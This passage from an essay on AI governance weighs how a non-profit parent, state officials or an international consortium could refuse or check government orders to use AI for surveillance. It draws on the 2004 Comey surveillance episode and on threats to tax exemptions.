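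A non-profit parent could also refuse the order. The OpenAI Foundation could replace company directors who accepted it, although its safety committee's power might not cover surveillance by an existing customer. If the Foundation agreed to the order, a state attorney general, whom the president cannot dismiss, could ask a court to find that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. But the federal government could threaten the parent's tax exemption as well as the company's contracts. Trump said in May 2025 that he would take away Harvard University's exemption, although federal law forbids a president from asking the tax authority to investigate a particular taxpayer.

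If the head of a state agency refused an order and lost the job, the order would pass to a successor, and lawyers and staff would have to decide whether to go along with it. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify part of a secret surveillance programme as lawful. President George W. Bush renewed it without him, and agreed to changes only after Comey, the head of the FBI and other officials prepared to resign. Some of the collection stopped, but it resumed that July with a secret court's approval. The public did not learn of the programme until late 2005. If AI did the work of the lawyers and analysts, a president would have fewer resignations to fear. A law requiring a named official to sign each such order would preserve part of this check.

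At an international body, the council could refuse a demand from the host government, because a treaty would normally place the body outside that government's authority. In a partnership led by the United States, Washington would make the decisions and its allies could only object or leave. Forethought's plan gives allies more power, since founders could withhold their parts of the encrypted weights or shut down the data centres if the host seized the model. These powers would not stop a member government with ordinary access from submitting surveillance work in small pieces, as translation or data sorting, and other members might tolerate this because they did the same. That government's citizens would find it hard to sue the body, because treaties usually give international organisations immunity in national courts. They would have to sue their own government and prove that it had watched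 them.
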